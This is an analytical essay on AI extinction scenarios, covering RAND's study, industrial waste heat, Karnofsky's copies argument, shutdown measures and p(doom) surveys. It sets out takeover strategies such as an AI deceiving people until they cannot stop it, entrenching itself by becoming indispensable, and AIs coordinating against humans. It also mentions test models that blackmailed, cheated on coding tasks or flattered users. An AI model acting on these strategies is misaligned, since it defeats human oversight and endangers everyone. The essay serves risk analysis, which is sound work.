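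Even if people survived comfortably, they might have no say over anything important. They might keep the Earth, its sunlight and better medicine than anyone has now, while an AI decided what happened everywhere else and how many children they could have. Yudkowsky and Soares call the loss of all but a billionth of the universe a tragedy on a cosmic scale, and Christiano also cares a great deal about whether humanity builds a flourishing civilisation, not only whether it survives. Someone who mainly wants their family to live may see an enormous difference between a 25 percent and a 95 percent chance of extinction after a takeover, but Greenblatt thinks that difference would hardly change what anyone should do now.

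## How hard is it to kill everyone, and does industrial expansion make it easier?

An AI that did nothing to spare people could still fail to kill all of them. Eight billion people live in almost every climate on Earth, and a disaster that killed nearly everyone might leave enough survivors to rebuild the population. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that extinction therefore needs its own explanation, beyond an account of how a catastrophe could happen. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why people fail to stop the process and why nobody adapts to it or recovers afterwards.

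### RAND's attempt to rule it out

The most direct attempt to answer the question is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American think tank. They hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then looked for a scenario that would disprove it.

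Vermeer describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction. They examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate.

RAND's 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. The world has a little over 12,000 warheads, too few to hit everyone directly or to contaminate all the farmland. Even if the warheads set fire to the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs.

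The team could not establish that a disease would cause extinction, but could not rule it out either. People in remote communities would be the hardest to reach, and they would cut themselves off as soon as they heard what was happening. An AI would have to keep hunting for them after the people who ran its power stations and data centres had died.

Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone either, because some people could move toward the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Enough of them would make all of Earth uninhabitable. The RAND team called this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis" but wasn't sure what an AI would contribute to such a scenario, according to quotations in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

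They concluded that none of the three would plausibly end humanity unless somebody was "intentionally seeking that outcome", and that even then it would be very difficult. An AI would need to have extinction as its objective, control the necessary physical systems, keep running without human maintainers, and persuade or deceive people for long enough to finish.

This result is weaker than the study's original hypothesis. One of the three scenarios may refute that hypothesis, and another remains open. The study also accepts that an attacker could combine several methods, and that a small surviving population would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

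### The last few thousand people

According to Vermeer, a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. The table shows how much larger a fall to that level would be than the fall in any historical disaster, measured in halvings of the population.

| Share of people who die | Comparison | Survivors out of 8.2 billion | Halvings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | The 1918 influenza, at a high estimate | 7.8 billion | 0.1 |
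| 61% | Nuclear war between the United States and Russia, as modelled by Xia and colleagues | 3.2 billion | 1.4 |
| 90% | Epidemics among the indigenous peoples of the Americas after 1492 | 820 million | 3.3 |
| 99.99% | A hypothetical disease | 820,000 | 13 |
| 99.99994% | None | 5,000 | 21 |

Survivors would also inherit grain, tools, seeds, libraries and more land than they could use. The world's grain stocks could feed 820,000 people for about 3,000 years. Most of the grain would rot or be in the wrong place, but people near a large store would have several years to learn to farm.

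Survival would be somewhat harder than the numbers make it look. If the 820,000 lived in a thousand separate groups, each group could die out on its own from a bad harvest or a lack of partners. Still, people who lived through a war or an epidemic could expect conditions to improve. The soot from a nuclear war would fall out of the air within about a decade, and an epidemic ends when it runs out of people to infect.

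### A disaster that keeps growing

The RAND team didn't model an AI that has its own mines, factories and power plants and keeps building more of them. Such an industry would be a slow way to kill most of humanity, but it would leave survivors much worse off than a war or an epidemic would, because conditions would keep getting worse for as long as the industry grew. People who found a cool valley or an unused field after the industry doubled in size might lose it when the industry doubled again, even if no machine was looking for them.

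Three of RAND's four requirements change as a result. The AI wouldn't need extinction as its objective, because it would have other reasons to build. Having its own industry would give it control of physical systems and let it run without human maintainers. It might still have to deceive people until they could no longer stop it.

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, objects that RAND's team gave no reason why a future AI would limit itself to three methods. One reader replied that the group should have offered a concrete counterexample. Industrial expansion is a reasonable candidate, and unlike most proposals about what a superintelligence might do, it can be partly quantified.

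A shelter with its own reactor and indoor farms might stay cool even if the surface were lethally hot. Some submarine reactors run for about 30 years on one load of fuel, three times as long as a nuclear winter would last. But a machine industry might never go away, so the people inside would eventually need more fuel, spare parts and space for later generations. A few shelters could delay extinction for decades, but the survivors would have nowhere to recover.

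Whether industrial expansion would kill everyone depends largely on where it stops. An AI that stopped at 1,000 TW of solar power in the deserts would leave most people alive. If the AI used power plants that burn fuel, their output would have to double between six and seven times to go from causing 0.6 °C of warming to making the surface so hot that almost nobody could survive outdoors. Stopping somewhere in that range could kill billions of people but leave millions alive near the poles. Extinction would be likely only if the AI kept expanding well past the point where most people had died.

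Some sceptics think a superintelligent AI would destroy itself before it could kill everyone. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a map of the arguments on both sides of the AI debate, includes one speaker's claim that a system which ruins its local environment can't spread over the planet. This is true of an animal that eats all its food, but it is less convincing for machines that run on sunlight or fusion, because they could keep working in conditions that had killed every person. The same speaker argued that the Earth doesn't have enough energy and materials for a runaway AI. Shortages of particular metals might slow one down, but the seas hold many times the fusion fuel needed to make the Earth uninhabitable.

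### Greenhouse gases or waste heat

RAND's gas scenario and the waste heat from power plants would both kill people by warming the planet, but the gas scenario would require far less industry. Vermeer writes that the necessary gases would weigh less than the plastic people make in a year, so an industry no larger than today's could produce them. Warming the Earth by even 6 °C with waste heat would take about 500 times as much energy as humanity uses.

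The gases would also go on trapping heat for centuries after every factory closed. Power plants would stop releasing heat the day they shut down, and the planet would then begin to cool, though the oceans would cool slowly.

But an indifferent AI would have no use for the gases and might want fewer of them. At any given surface temperature, a stronger greenhouse effect lets less heat escape, so the machines can use less power. An AI near the planet's heat limit would gain by removing greenhouse gases from the air. The gas scenario therefore suits an AI that wants people dead while they still run the world, and the study is probably right that such an AI would have to act in secret. Waste heat is hard to hide at a dangerous scale, but an AI already in control wouldn't need to hide it.

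According to the study, nobody could release enough of the gases unintentionally, which is surely right for today's industry. Factories leak roughly 30,000 tonnes a year of the longest-lived kinds as by-products, and at that rate a lethal quantity would take something like ten thousand years to build up. With an industry fifty times as large and no better filters, it would take about two hundred years. That could matter if an AI stopped expanding industry at a size that seemed safe and then ran it for centuries. In a faster expansion, the heat or the loss of farmland would kill people long before the gases did.

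### Does takeover have to come first?

An industry that starts with 0.2 TW, one percent of humanity's power, has to double nearly 16 times to reach 10,000 TW. If it doubles every year, people have almost 16 years to respond. Even if it doubles every 16 days, they have about eight months. Power plants and smelters are hard to hide and easy to damage. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five things that an AI operating globally would depend on: data centres, networks, robots, production and power. People who still had working armies could attack any of them.

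So the AI would have to be beyond human interference before its industry became lethal, but it could start building much earlier. People might even do the early building themselves. RAND warned in another paper that millions of robots might one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. If companies had already built robots and automated factories around the world for profit, an AI could take over a large industry instead of building one in secret.

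Another sceptical argument in *Why They Disagree* is that an AI could destroy itself by attacking too early. The speaker expects superintelligence to arrive before machines can maintain themselves. An AI that brought down civilisation at that stage would lose its electricity and spare parts and stop running, while some people survived. This is a good argument against expecting an early massacre, and it implies that people would have some leverage for as long as the AI needed them. The argument no longer holds once industry can run and repair itself, which the expansion scenario assumes.

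### Defeat by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that an AI would not have to be superintelligent to take control. He imagined an AI that could do anything a person can do working remotely at a computer, and no more. He also assumed that training it would take far more computing power than running it.

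He calculated from the researcher Ajeya Cotra's estimates of both that whoever trained the first such AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is equivalent to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could research how to run more copies on each computer and earn money to buy more computers, so their number might soon reach billions.

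Even if each copy needed a hundred times as much computing power as he assumed, there would still be several million copies, more than all the active and reserve members of the US armed forces.

The AIs would all be running on computers that people own and could unplug. Karnofsky agrees this would make things harder for them. He expects them to find somewhere safe, perhaps with the help of human allies, and grow from there until attacking them looked too dangerous. He also expects warning signs, but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can go from obedience to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning.

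The hardest objection for him is that different companies and governments would have their own AIs, which could check one another. He answers that this wouldn't help if the AIs cooperated against people. That may be true, but he deliberately sets aside the question of why AIs would turn on humanity and assumes that they all do and that they coordinate. Copies of a single model might coordinate easily. AIs with different makers and different goals would have less reason to trust each other, and any of them might do better by reporting the plot.

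If Karnofsky is right, even the later stages of the extinction scenario might not require superintelligence. AIs no more intelligent than human engineers could presumably run an industry like the one Binder describes, which doubles every one or two years with robots doing the work people do now. Its energy use would grow from today's level to 10,000 TW in 9 to 18 years if it had enough fuel.

An AI might also be able to take control by killing very few people. The Existential Risk Observatory points out that the Netherlands, with nine million people, surrendered to Germany in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of them, or roughly 0.01 percent. It argues that an AI need only win control, after which it could cause extinction by any method and as slowly as it liked. The point about control is persuasive, and it exposes a gap in the RAND study, which assessed each method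 by whether it could kill everyone directly. But extinction would still depend on the AI wanting it. Industrial expansion would explain why people might die after surrendering, even if the AI had nothing further to gain from killing them.

### Fighting back

Gruetzemacher divides cases in which people lose control of an AI into those where regaining control would be "extremely costly" and those where it would be "impossible". In the worst cases of the first kind, governments would shut down power and production and accept catastrophic harm to their own people to prevent something worse.

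The harm done by shutting down an AI's industry would depend on how much people relied on it. If the AI built a separate industry in the desert, governments could bomb it without starving anyone, but if the same power plants and robots also produced most of the world's food, shutting them down could kill billions. An AI that made itself useful for long enough might therefore be safer from attack than one that relied on physical defenses, and people might put off the decision to shut it down while its industry doubled several more times.

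Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) examines three emergency measures against an AI that has already spread around the world: disabling electronics with a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, shutting down the global internet, and sending specialised AI tools after the rogue one. Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) reports that Vermeer found none of them reliable. Officials might also lose time working out what was happening. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes a simulated meeting of the US National Security Council about a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents, where finding out who was responsible became one of the participants' main problems.

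*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* discusses a more hopeful RAND paper, according to which practical safeguards should be able to protect critical infrastructure even from a superintelligence. Gruetzemacher similarly argues that people don't have to outsmart the AI if its machines can't get around the laws of physics and mathematics. He therefore recommends cryptographic locks in robots' hardware and power-plant shutdown switches that only a human can physically operate. These safeguards would work best if engineers installed them while people were still building the robots and power plants, and they would do little about a factory that an AI had designed for itself.

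### Extinction in the wider literature

In *Extinction of the human species*, a University of Cambridge review, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) largely agrees with RAND on familiar threats. Nuclear war appears unlikely to cause extinction directly, and he knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could. The long survival of the genus *Homo* suggests that natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of wiping us out in any year. He calls total extinction "a very high bar", even for several disasters combined.

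Biodiversity might collapse at 6 °C of warming, but the review also gives a reason to doubt that people would die out at that point. One survey that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites concludes that human civilisation would survive unless something like 90 percent of biodiversity disappeared. Civilisation could still starve later if machines took its fields, but the ecological threshold alone is weak evidence of whether the last few thousand people would die.

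He thinks losing control of a superhuman system is the AI scenario most directly connected to extinction. His example is an AI that modifies the Earth's environment on a large scale because it is indifferent to whether people survive. This is side-effect extinction, but he discusses it in only part of a sentence and gives no mechanism or quantities.

Chin (2025) observes in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that arguments about a sudden AI takeover typically don't spell out the physical steps to catastrophe. The paper maps such steps for six kinds of risk. In its takeover pathway, which comes from a work of fiction, a superintelligent AI kills everyone with biological weapons and drones. Its environmental pathway leads from energy-hungry data centres to carbon emissions and ordinary climate change, with people in charge throughout.

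Side-effect extinction combines the powerful AI of the first pathway with the unintended pollution of the second, and Chin's scheme has no separate place for it. The distinction matters because people have dealt successfully with industrial pollution before. Chin's example is the damage to the ozone layer from chemicals in refrigerators and air conditioners. Scientists warned of it in 1974, and in 1987 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which phased the chemicals out. An industry that doubled every year would grow about 8,000-fold in those thirteen years.

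## How much belief does a scenario deserve when nobody can test it?

Nobody can test what a misaligned superintelligence would do to the Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares think we can foresee the outcome anyway, because the end of a process is often much easier to predict than its course. They call a prediction about the end an "easy call" and one about the date or the route a "hard call". In his review of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler gives the example of an ice cube in a cup of water, which will melt even though nobody can predict how each molecule will move.

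### Why we know the ice will melt

We can be confident that the ice cube will melt because heat flows from warmer things to colder ones until their temperatures are equal, whatever the individual molecules do. Melting a gram of ice takes 334 joules, and a gram of water gives up about 4.2 joules for each degree it cools. In an insulated cup, 200 grams of water at 20 °C can release about 16,700 joules before it reaches freezing point, while melting a 20-gram ice cube takes only about 6,700. But even this easy call depends on the quantities, because if we put 100 grams of ice into 100 grams of water at 20 °C, only a quarter of the ice melts.

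The physical part of the extinction scenarios works in much the same way. If power plants release 10,000 TW of heat, the Earth will warm by roughly 6 °C whatever the power is for.

To predict extinction confidently, we would need to be about as certain that a capable AI will keep taking energy and matter as we are that heat flows from warm to cold. We know of no comparable law about what an AI will do. Instrumental convergence is the obvious candidate, but it is most convincing for an AI that maximises something. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could agree on red cubes, but if there isn't enough energy for both projects, they are rivals. An AI that maximised nothing might never become our rival in this way, and nobody has shown that training produces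 maximisers.

In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares repeat their comparison with the chess program Stockfish. We expect Stockfish to beat us because we know its record and its goal, which its programmers chose. The comparison is a good reason to expect a superintelligence to get what it wants, but we can't infer from it what that will be, since a superintelligence that wanted people to flourish would presumably succeed too.

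*Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?* treats it as an easy call that somebody will eventually harvest most of the matter in the universe for some purpose, since a single spacefaring species or AI would be enough to start the process. If this is as predictable as melting ice, it is a little odd that we see no sign of it. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, quotes Carl Sagan discussing the same puzzle in 1978. Intelligent life may be very rare, or expansion may be less inevitable than it looks. The prediction would also come true if humans did the harvesting, so it is weak evidence about whether an AI would kill us.

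### One route or many

Adding detail to a story makes it easier to picture but less likely to be true. Suppose that each of the four links in the chain (the AI wants resources, it expands fast, the expansion is lethal, and the AI doesn't spare people) has an 80 percent chance of holding, given the ones before it. The chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or 41 percent. If the story also says that the AI relies on fusion (50 percent) and goes on to boil the oceans (20 percent), its chance falls to 4 percent. Someone who rejects the boiling oceans as absurd has therefore rejected only a small part of the danger.

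Extinction is more probable if it could happen in several ways. Suppose that heat, the loss of sunlight and land, and the conversion of matter each have a 30 percent chance of killing everyone. If these chances were independent, the probability that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent.

But all three routes require an AI that expands. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance of such an AI, and that each route then has an independent 75 percent chance of killing everyone. Each route still has a 30 percent chance overall, but the total chance of extinction is now 0.4 × (1 − 0.25³), or 39 percent. The table shows how the total changes as we add routes with the same invented numbers.

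| Number of routes | Total chance if the routes are independent | Total chance if all require an AI that expands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 38% |
| 3 | 66% | 39% |
| 10 | 97% | 40% |

Adding more routes to extinction cannot raise the last column above 40 percent. A long list of routes is persuasive only if they don't all depend on the same assumption.

*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that AI could outperform people by many routes, such as speed, mathematical ability or the use of more hardware. Any one of these might be enough, so AI would stay near the human level while society adapted only if all of them failed.

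*AI doom is not only disjunctive* argues that several things must go wrong for any one AI project to end in disaster, but that the world will probably have many projects. If twenty projects each had an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 64 percent. If the whole risk came from a flaw in a method that all twenty used, the chance would be 5 percent. Real projects probably fall between these two cases, because companies copy each other's methods but differ in how careful they are.

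Scott Alexander argues in his *Book Review* that a sceptic can't get the danger very low by listing all the steps that might fail. He thinks it is hard to choose probabilities that leave less than a 5 to 10 percent chance of the worst outcome within a decade. This seems too strong, since somebody who gives each of four steps a 47 percent chance of happening gets just under 5 percent. However, people who multiply probabilities like this often forget that success at one step makes success at the others more likely, since an AI that has defeated every attempt to stop it is probably also good at building factories.

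### Three unsettled questions

In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal and security site Lawfare, Kraus (2025) asks how hard it is to align a superintelligence, whether a misaligned one would defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds one. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares don't settle any of these questions, and perhaps can't.

Yudkowsky and Soares support their pessimism about alignment by comparing AI training to evolution, which gave humans a taste for ice cream that nobody could have predicted. Kraus replies that evolution had no engineers who could pause it, run tests and make changes. He also hopes that AI systems will help with alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI good enough to solve the problem would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people couldn't tell a correct solution from a wrong one.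 Kraus finds it hard to rule out an AI capable enough to be useful and safe enough to work with.

A misaligned AI might also lose. Companies could guard their models better and use cheap AIs to watch the powerful ones. Other capable AIs might resist it, though Yudkowsky and Soares think the AIs could side with each other against people, as Karnofsky assumes.

Kraus's main complaint about the years before superintelligence is that the world in the Sable story is implausibly passive. Sable can prove the Riemann hypothesis, yet its makers do no real safety testing and no government has meaningful rules for AI.

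Events in 2026 partly tested Kraus's claim that people would notice, and Kraus was right. In June, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. In September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warned that the race to superintelligence risked human extinction, and his posts received more than 170 million views within days. However, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) reports that OpenAI kept racing and released AI-generated work on the Riemann hypothesis in October.

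### A theory that fits everything?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, of the AI company Mechanize, raise the more basic objection that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes no testable predictions about current AIs. Millions of people use AI every day and rarely catch it plotting to kill everyone. When critics point this out, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers trained the chatbots to seem friendly, and that most goals that could make an AI act friendly would turn out badly in a superintelligence.

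Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, and we can imagine many motives other than generosity for sharing them, but we eat them unless we have specific evidence of a plot.

The comparison exposes a weakness in arguments based on counting possible goals, such as Thorstad's, but it also assumes the answer. We trust the colleague because we know a lot about people who bake, but nobody has any experience with superintelligences.

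Friendly chatbots may be only weak evidence that current training methods are safe. Suppose we start with even odds that these methods lead to dangerous goals. We might expect well-behaved chatbots with a probability of 99 percent if the methods are safe, and 90 percent if they aren't, because an AI with dangerous goals has good reasons to behave while it is weak. Under these assumptions, seeing well-behaved chatbots should lower our estimate of the chance of dangerous goals from 50 percent to about 48.

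The good behaviour of present AIs is weak evidence against the theory, as Yudkowsky and Soares say. But that behaviour can't give the theory much support either, because its rival predicts almost the same behaviour. Yudkowsky once told a journalist that he had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI, according to Kraus. Such confidence has to come almost entirely from theoretical arguments, which are disputed.

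Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence of bad behaviour, such as models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks or flattered users. They have a reasonable case for giving this evidence more weight than good behaviour, since the models did these things despite their training. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and flattery are human failings, not signs of an alien mind. But humans have often taken land from weaker peoples without hating them, and an AI wouldn't need alien motives to do the same.

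A claim that we can't test yet may still be true. The objection that these scenarios are unfalsifiable weakens the claim that extinction is nearly certain much more than the claim that the danger is real. It hardly affects the calculations about heat and sunlight, which anyone can check.

### Failed forecasts and suspect motives

The philosopher Émile Torres attacks Yudkowsky's record of predictions in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*. In 1996, Yudkowsky predicted that computers would overtake human intelligence in 2021, then changed the date to 2025. He also expected nanotechnology to kill everyone by 2010 and his own institute to build a superintelligence around 2008 or 2010.

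Yudkowsky has disowned what he wrote before 2002, and the 2025 book gives no date. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* criticizes him more carefully, drawing on old papers, blog posts and mailing lists. It says that a dramatic and confident belief about technology guided each stage of his career, and that the older beliefs have now been refuted. That is a good reason to discount his confidence, especially about molecular machines, but other people can check his arguments without trusting him.

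Armstrong and Sotala studied 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'. People most often predicted that AI was 15 to 25 years away.

Torres also accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of not really wanting to save our species. They want somebody to build a superintelligence eventually, once it is safe, and they hope for a future full of technologically enhanced beings. Torres quotes Yudkowsky saying he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to bring about godlike beings who cared about each other and had fun. Yudkowsky added that this is not the choice we face.

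The quotation is startling, and readers may reasonably want to know about it before they adopt his politics. But the book is more open to AI than Torres suggests, since Adler quotes a passage in which the writers say they don't want to stop AI forever. Torres also agrees with them about extinction. Torres thinks that an uncontrolled superintelligence would probably destroy us unintentionally, much as people building a road destroy ant colonies, and that no superintelligence could be controlled. Anyone who accepts this should be more worried than Yudkowsky.

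### Power, whoever holds it

Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the debate puts too much emphasis on AI going rogue. He thinks the fundamental danger is the power a superintelligence would give whoever used it. He worries about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple technologies that could let a small group end humanity, such as an engineered virus. Many people find it hard to believe that machines will escape our control, and he thinks this leads them to wrongly dismiss the whole danger.

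His argument applies only partly to the resource scenarios. The heat from 10,000 TW of reactors would be just as deadly if an obedient AI had built them for a government. But nobody could build that many reactors cheaply or in secret, and the people giving the orders would need a habitable planet themselves. Rival countries might still each refuse to be the first to stop. Losing control matters more here than it does for a virus, because the people with the strongest reason to stop would no longer be in charge.

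### Is it fair to ask for details?

Sceptics often want a detailed account of how AI would kill everyone, and Nielsen sympathises. When the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, they explained which materials could sustain a chain reaction and how this related to German trade policy, rather than asking him to trust their intuition.

However, he sees three obstacles to doing the same for superintelligence. If people can describe a route to extinction in detail, finding it didn't take superhuman intelligence. A convincing warning would probably lead people to prevent the disaster. And anyone who knew a workable method would be wise not to publish it.

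The last obstacle hardly applies to the resource routes. Researchers can safely publish how much the Earth would warm if machines used 500 times as much energy as we do, because nobody can act on the information. So it is fair to demand physical details from people who predict this kind of extinction, though less fair to demand the exact design of the reactors or a step-by-step account of how the AI would win.

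Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of H. G. Wells, who got the idea of atomic bombs right but the details wrong. In a 1914 novel, he imagined bombs that went on burning for days. Real ones explode at once, but Roosevelt would still have been wrong to dismiss Einstein's letter as science fiction. The example shows that a story can be right, though novelists have also described many inventions that were never built.

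Klainerman thinks the people who predict an intelligence explosion should have to explain how it would work. He compares self-improving AI to chemists' attempts to make life from non-living ingredients. After seventy years, chemists can produce many of the parts but can't get them to sustain one another. He argues that AI can likewise improve pieces of its own software under human direction, but that this is very different from a system that keeps improving by itself.

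A similar doubt applies to factories that build factories, but the world economy already makes all its own machines with the help of human workers. It is not yet known whether robots can replace those workers. Replacing them would be hard, but how to do it looks less mysterious than the origin of life.

Nielsen compares the present debate to the early study of climate change. At the beginning of the twentieth century, the scientists Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions about carbon dioxide because they believed different simple models. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s. Nielsen thinks our understanding of superintelligence is still at the stage of simple models, and that people disagree largely because some of them demand more proof than others. The extinction scenarios use fairly good physics for the planet but only simple models of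 the AI's motives.

### What the surveys measure

In 1662, the London merchant John Graunt used parish records to estimate that about 36 of every 100 children died before the age of six. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts his figure, which anyone could check, with p(doom), a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collected some estimates of the probability that AI causes doom in September 2026. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put it at 99.99 percent, Elon Musk at around 20 percent, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at 10 to 25 percent, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton at 10 to 20 percent. Yann LeCun considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control that everyone survives.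 Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess".

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5 percent, but the mean was 16.2 percent because a minority gave very high numbers.

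An expert in AI is not necessarily an expert in its dangers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many skilled AI researchers had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety.

Forecasting tournaments also include superforecasters, people who have been unusually accurate about other questions. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with superforecasters and experts between June and October 2022. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 percent, compared with 3 percent for the AI experts. But the superforecasters badly underestimated the pace of AI progress. According to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*, they gave a 2.3 percent chance to AI reaching the gold-medal standard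 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

The institute's newest figures come from a panel it surveyed in May and June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) estimates the chance that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of humanity dies within five years. The experts' answers depended heavily on whether AI in 2030 was still only a capable assistant or could match the best humans at mental and physical work.

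| Who | What they estimated | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment, at any time | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 (median) | AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 (median) | AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 | 3% |
| AI experts, 2026 (median) | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100, after slow progress | 2% |
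| AI experts, 2026 (median) | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100, after rapid progress | 10% |

These figures, too, cover every way that AI could cause the outcome, including engineered diseases and wars that people start, so none of them measures the danger from an AI's use of energy and matter. A person who gave 10 percent could be thinking only of viruses. The researchers' 5 percent also includes futures in which people lose power but stay alive, and the 2026 figures include disasters that most of humanity survives. When the panel considered much smaller disasters, the forecasters most often expected cyberattacks and infrastructure errors, which have little to do with an AI overheating the planet.

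To estimate how likely the resource routes are, we would need a probability for each step. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) breaks AI doom into four steps and reports that nobody seems to have asked experts about them separately.

The nearest thing to an estimate for this scenario is Ryan Greenblatt's rough guess that industrial expansion would kill everyone in about 15 percent of AI takeovers. If the chance of a takeover is 10 percent, that guess implies a 1.5 percent chance of this kind of extinction, and if it is 90 percent, the result is 13.5 percent. People who accept his guess can therefore reach very different estimates because they disagree about the chance of a takeover, even if they agree about industrial expansion.

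### Deciding without a reliable number

Adler argues that even a 1 or 2 percent chance of everyone dying would be outrageous to tolerate if we could do something about it. But people make similar claims about many other dangers. Alexander mentions falling sperm counts, disappearing insects and collapsing birth rates. Most of us can't study each one properly, so we wait for better evidence.

Alexander defends this habit up to a point. Without it, we would have upended society dozens of times for disasters that never came, and fear of overpopulation did lead governments to sterilise millions of people by force. But the same habit left countries unprepared in early 2020, when it was already clear that COVID would spread beyond China. Alexander thinks AI deserves more concern than sperm counts, partly because a superintelligence would be hard to stop after the fact, though he admits he has no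 conclusive argument.

The weight we give the resource scenarios should also depend on the decision we are making. Guarding AI models against theft, or testing them before release, would help against engineered viruses and deliberate attacks too, so a person could support both while rejecting the scenario in which heat from machines boils the oceans. A limit on how much heat machines may release would be harder to justify without believing that scenario.
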